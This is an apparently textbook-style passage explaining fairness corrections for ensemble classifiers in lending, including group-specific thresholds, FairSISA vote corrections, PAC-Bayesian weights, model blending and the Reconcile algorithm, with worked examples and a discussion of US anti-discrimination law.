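A lender that finds a gap between groups in its final decisions can adjust the combined output, for example with a different cut-off for each group, or change how much each sub-model counts. Neither requires retraining the sub-models. The lender could instead constrain each sub-model separately, as *OxEnsemble* does, but this requires access to every sub-model, and the combined vote can still have a gap.

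### Group-specific thresholds

Hardt and colleagues developed a correction for models that are already trained. It needs held-out data showing each person's score, group and true outcome. Suppose the lender has this data for 100 applicants from each group. The table shows whom the lender would approve at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Group A, would repay (of 60) | Group A, would default (of 40) | Group B, would repay (of 40) | Group B, would default (of 60) |
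|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 39 (65%) | 4 (10%) | 20 (50%) | 8 (13%) |
| 0.5 | 48 (80%) | 8 (20%) | 28 (70%) | 18 (30%) |
| 0.4 | 56 (93%) | 16 (40%) | 32 (80%) | 27 (45%) |

The lender now uses 0.5 for everyone, so its EOD is −0.10. To remove that gap, it takes these steps:

1. Calculate each group's recall and false positive rate at every cut-off.
2. Decide how much it costs to refuse a repayer and to approve a defaulter.
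3. For each level of recall that both groups could have, find the two cut-offs that produce it and add up the costs.
4. Use the cheapest pair.

One option is to keep the cut-off at 0.5 for group A and lower it to 0.4 for group B, which gives both groups a recall of 80%. Four more repayers and nine more defaulters in group B then get loans. Another option is to raise group A's cut-off to a point between 0.5 and 0.6 where its recall is 70%. The first option results in 55 mistakes in 200 decisions and the second in about 53, compared with 50 before the correction. A lender that counts both kinds of mistake equally would therefore choose the second, which refuses six more repayers in group A and helps nobody in group B.

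Equal recall doesn't require randomness if the scores are fine-grained enough. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter standard, equalised odds, which requires both recall and false positive rates to be equal. In this example, no pair of fixed cut-offs achieves both, except by approving everyone or no one, because group A has the higher recall at any false positive rate. The lender has to bring group A down to rates that group B can reach, and group B's current 70% recall and 30% false positive rate would cost the lender least.

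The lender can do this by randomising between two cut-offs. Three quarters of group A's applicants, chosen at random, face a cut-off of 0.4, and the rest face one that nobody passes. This approves 0.75 × 56 = 42 repayers, or 70%, and 0.75 × 16 = 12 defaulters, or 30%. The lender wouldn't need to randomise if some useful pair of cut-offs, one for each group, gave both groups the same recall and false positive rate.

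### Equality by making one group worse off

The lottery closes the gap between the groups by reducing accuracy in group A from 80% to 70%, and it changes nothing for group B. In group A, six people who would have repaid lose their loans, and four more who would default receive them. Critics call this levelling down. A lender could also satisfy equalised odds by refusing everyone, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge.

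They defend equalised odds by arguing that it makes the lender lose out when its predictions about group B are poor, which gives it a reason to improve them. If better data brought group B's recall to 80% and its false positive rate to 20%, the lender could end the lottery and again approve 48 repayers in group A. But this works only if the lender can get better data. Until it does, some repayers in group A lose out too, because the lender refuses them loans by lottery.

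The lender can avoid levelling down by setting a minimum recall for every group, as *OxEnsemble* does in some of its tests, or by only lowering cut-offs. In the example, lowering group B's cut-off means accepting nine more defaults per 100 applicants from that group. It is also doubtful whether this helps the people who default.

### Correcting before or after the vote

With several members, the lender must also decide whether to apply the correction before or after combining their outputs. *FairSISA* (Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues, 2023) compared the options for SISA, a system designed to remove people's data on request. SISA splits the training data at random into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by majority vote. If a customer asks a bank to delete their record, the bank has to retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

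The study adapted three language models, BERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT2, to detect toxic posts in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. It compared posts that mention religion with posts that don't, and likewise for race, so the groups consist of posts, not people. As the number of shards rose from one to seven, accuracy generally fell, while the gap in equalised odds grew in some cases and shrank in others. With BERT and religion, three shards were consistently less fair than a single model. Kadhe and colleagues published these results as charts without exact figures, so the size of the loss is hard to state.

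A hard vote leaves no score to compare with a new cut-off. The correction therefore sets four probabilities, which are the chances of approval after a yes and after a no in each group. If the lender's current decisions came from a hard vote, equalised odds would require it to approve five in six of group A's yes results and one in six of its noes. Kadhe and colleagues tried this correction in three places:

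- **After the vote:** take the majority and correct the result.
- **Before the vote:** correct each model separately, then take the majority.
- **Instead of the vote:** choose a probability of approval for every pattern of votes in each group.

The third method can treat the votes "yes, no, no" differently from "no, no, yes", which is useful if the first model is more reliable for one group. Kadhe and colleagues prove that no other rule based only on the models' votes and the person's group can satisfy equalised odds with fewer errors. Correcting after the vote is a special case of the third method, in which every pattern with the same majority gets the same probability.

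In the experiments, however, correcting each model before the vote generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and correcting after the vote generally gave the worst. The theoretically optimal method usually had the highest accuracy, but its fairness gap was moderate.

The proof assumes that the developer knows exactly how often each pattern of votes occurs in each group, for each true outcome. In practice the developer has to estimate these frequencies, and the number of probabilities to set doubles with every added model, from 16 for three models to 256 for seven and more than four million for 21. With seven models and 1,000 held-out cases per group, the average pattern would have fewer than eight cases in each group. Correcting members one at a time needs only four probabilities per model, but it doesn't guarantee that the combined vote will be fair.

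The optimal method did better when the shards themselves were unbalanced. In this test, one shard had equal numbers of toxic and harmless posts with and without mentions of religion, and the others shared the rest. Without correction, the gap was much larger than with random shards. The optimal method had the highest accuracy and a very low gap. Shards could be unbalanced in practice, because a company might put the people most likely to request deletion into the same shards to reduce retraining.

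Later studies have tested where to put the correction in other kinds of ensemble. *OxEnsemble* also did better with fair members than with thresholds set after the vote, but thresholds set after averaging worked well for Schweighofer and colleagues. Their method had a continuous score to work with and many more held-out examples, so the two results don't contradict each other. (They also used different fairness measures.)

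### Choosing weights that come with a guarantee

Instead of correcting a vote, a lender can train its weights with fairness in mind. Bastian and colleagues do this with PAC-Bayesian theory, which uses training data to calculate limits on how a combination of models will perform on new people. Their method aims to minimise

(1 − λ) × (upper limit on the vote's error) + λ × (upper limit on the vote's gap)

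where λ sets the importance of fairness. The limit on the gap comes from an upper and a lower limit on each group's rate. It is the larger of two differences, A's upper limit minus B's lower limit and B's upper limit minus A's lower limit. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the true gap is no larger than this.

Standard theory gives limits for random selection among the members. To get limits for the vote, Bastian and colleagues assume the worst about how the members' decisions overlap, and these limits depend heavily on the members' weights. Suppose we know from the data that random selection among three members would refuse between 18% and 22% of each group. The table gives the resulting limits for the vote.

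| Members' weights | Share of each group that the vote might refuse | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0% to 33% | 33 points |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 9% to 24% | 16 points |
| 1, 0, 0 | 18% to 22% | 4 points |

The guarantee is strongest when one member decides everything. After optimising the weights for random selection, the training method therefore adjusts them to tighten the limits for the vote, partly by setting the smallest to zero and increasing the largest. As a result, a lender that wants a strong guarantee may lose much of the benefit of having several members.

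Bastian and colleagues tested votes among simple members that each compare one feature with a cut-off. They used four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and MEPS. MEPS is a survey, and the task was to predict whether people had fewer than ten medical visits. The table gives results for men and women when the aim was a low SPD. The third column shows the error from giving everyone the more common answer, which would leave no gap.

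| | Vote's error | Error from one answer for all | SPD on new data, in points | Guaranteed limit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.3% | 24% | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| COMPAS | 36.3% | 47% | 14.9 | 24.2 |
| German Credit | 29.4% | 30% | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| MEPS | 15.1% | 18% | 4.5 | 39.8 |

The limit is informative for Adult but far too loose for MEPS, which has the most features. On German Credit, the vote is barely better than approving everyone, so its small gap is unimpressive.

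It's also unclear how much the fairness term affected the vote. On each dataset, the vote's average error was the same no matter which groups and which of three fairness measures the researchers trained it for. This suggests the method chose the same or nearly the same vote each time. Random selection had smaller gaps in several tests, but sometimes because its predictions were close to useless. On COMPAS, it reduced the SPD between men and women to 2.3 points, but its error rate was 49.4%.

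### Blending in a simpler model

*A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, from March 2026, describes a method for a lender that can't change its main model or see inside it. The lender adds a second, much simpler model and averages the two scores:

combined score = w × (main score) + (1 − w) × (simple score)

The weight w can be the same for everyone or vary with an applicant's features. Training sets w, and usually the simple model's parameters too, to minimise the distance from the main model's scores plus λ times the gap in average score between groups. A variant keeps both models fixed and trains only w.

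The simple model uses as few features as possible while keeping its own gap within a set tolerance. For Adult it uses only years of education, and for COMPAS only the severity of the charge. Suppose the main model's average score is 0.35 for women and 0.55 for men, and the simple model's averages are 0.45 and 0.47. With equal weights, the combined averages are 0.40 and 0.51, so the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.11. But the penalty applies to average scores, and a gap in approvals can reappear when the lender applies a threshold.

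The researchers tested the method on eight datasets, four of them with yes-or-no decisions. They compared it with five alternatives, checking whether any version of it was at least as accurate, had no larger gap in SPD or equalised odds, and was better on at least one of these three measures. This was true in 18 of 32 comparisons, but in only two of eight against the training method from Agarwal and colleagues, which picks at random from a set of classifiers.

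This test favours the new method, because one success among many attempts is enough. On Adult, four versions and seven values of λ gave it 28 attempts against each alternative. Two of the 18 successes were on German Credit, against alternatives with no gap. To match them, the new method also needed zero gaps, which any model can achieve by giving everyone the same answer. The researchers don't claim their method is better overall. They present it as a way to choose among different balances of accuracy and fairness.

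Results for other kinds of prediction were also mixed. When the method predicted law students' grades with a random forest as the main model, it reduced a measure of the gap between men and women from about 0.027 to 0.01, with a modest rise in error. It brought no clear improvement when the same kind of model was used to predict insurance charges.

### Using disagreement to find mistakes

The methods above all need group labels for the people in the training or held-out data. Reconcile, an algorithm by Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein, uses only the disagreement between two models. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues were the first to test it on real data, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025).

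The algorithm finds everyone whose scores from the two models differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.2. It splits these people into two groups by which model scored them higher. Within one of the groups, it compares each model's average score with how often the outcome occurred, then shifts the scores of a model that was wrong. It repeats this until fewer than a chosen share of people, such as 5%, have scores that differ by more than the chosen amount.

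For example, suppose two models disagree about 100 of 1,000 past borrowers. The first gives them an average score of 0.70, the second gives them an average of 0.40, and 45% of them repaid. The first model's average was 0.25 too high, so the algorithm subtracts 0.25 from its score for each of the 100. This lowers the model's average squared error by 0.1 × 0.25², or about 0.006. Every adjustment lowers the error on the data used to make it, so the process can't go on forever.

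Behzad and colleagues ran the algorithm 4,517 times on pairs of models, using data that included Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged more than 2,800. In nearly every case, no disagreements above 0.2 remained.

To test the effect on a minority, the researchers replaced one model's predictions for the second-largest racial group with random numbers. After reconciliation, that model was almost as accurate for the group as the other model. Averaging the two models would have left half of the random error in each score.

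The accompanying theorem offers much less protection than the experiment suggests. It covers only groups whose share of the population is at least

√(4ε + 3α)

where ε is the difference in scores that counts as a disagreement and α is the share of people about whom the models may still disagree. With the study's values of 0.2 and 0.05, this is 97%, so the theorem covers no minority at all. To cover a group that makes up 10% of the population, the lender could use 0.001 and 0.002, but it would need far more data to estimate such small differences.

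Random predictions are also an easy error to find, because they often differ greatly from a good model's scores. If one model scored everyone in group B 0.15 too low, the algorithm wouldn't detect it with ε set to 0.2. If both models made the same mistake, there would be no disagreement to find. Reconcile is also designed to improve accuracy, so it can leave a gap in approval rates or recall even when it works well.

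For more than two models, Behzad and colleagues apply Reconcile to two of them, keep one of the results, reconcile it with the next model, and so on. The squared error was on average 0.032 lower than that of a hard vote. But a hard vote outputs only 0 or 1, so its squared error is large when it is wrong. The study compared Reconcile with a plain average of scores on only one dataset, about crime rates, and the average had the lower error. Reconcile's clearer advantage is robustness. When the researchers replaced some of the models with random predictors, the vote often became less accurate after two or three replacements, while the reconciled result stayed fairly accurate as long as one good model remained.

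### What each method needs

| | Group label when deciding | Data for making the correction | Access to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on each member, as in *OxEnsemble* | No, but it estimates the group | Held-out outcomes and groups for every member | Full, including training |
| Weights with a guarantee, from Bastian and colleagues | No | Outcomes and groups in the training data | Each member's vote |
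| Blending in a simpler model | No | Scores and groups in the training data | The main model's score |
| Reconcile | No | Held-out outcomes, no groups | Each member's score |
| Group-specific thresholds | Yes | Held-out outcomes and groups | The final score |
| A probability for each pattern of votes, from Kadhe and colleagues | Yes | Held-out outcomes and groups for every pattern | Each member's vote |

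Group-specific thresholds are the easiest option to add to an existing system, and they act directly on its decisions. For a lender that buys its sub-models from other companies, these thresholds and blending may be the only options. But the thresholds have to be reset whenever a member changes, because the combined scores will change.

The amount of held-out data limits how precise the correction can be. If the lender has 50 held-out repayers from group B and their recall is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The lender could equalise recall on these people and still have a gap of ten points among new applicants. With 1,000 repayers, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

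### Using group membership in decisions

Group-specific thresholds also face a legal problem. With cut-offs of 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, a man and a woman who both score 0.45 get different decisions because of their sex. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race and sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is even more explicit, barring employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

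The lender may not have the necessary data, because US rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about race or sex outside mortgages and a few other cases. The lender could instead estimate each applicant's group from other features, but a court might not see much difference between using someone's recorded sex and using a prediction of it.

Recent policy has sharpened this conflict. In April 2026, the US consumer finance regulator decided to stop using statistical analyses of unintended bias, Bloomberg Government reported. That gave lenders one less reason to look for gaps their models create by accident. Deliberately treating applicants differently by race or sex is still banned, so a lender that corrects an accidental gap with separate cut-offs could face more legal risk than one that leaves the gap alone.

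Methods that apply the same rule to everyone are probably safer. A lender can use group data to choose among several sets of weights that are about equally accurate, then apply the chosen set to all applicants without knowing their group. Behzad and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that companies should have a duty to search for the least discriminatory of their equally good models. But choosing weights because of their effect on particular groups is a deliberate use of group membership, and a lender would need legal advice on whether that is allowed for its product.
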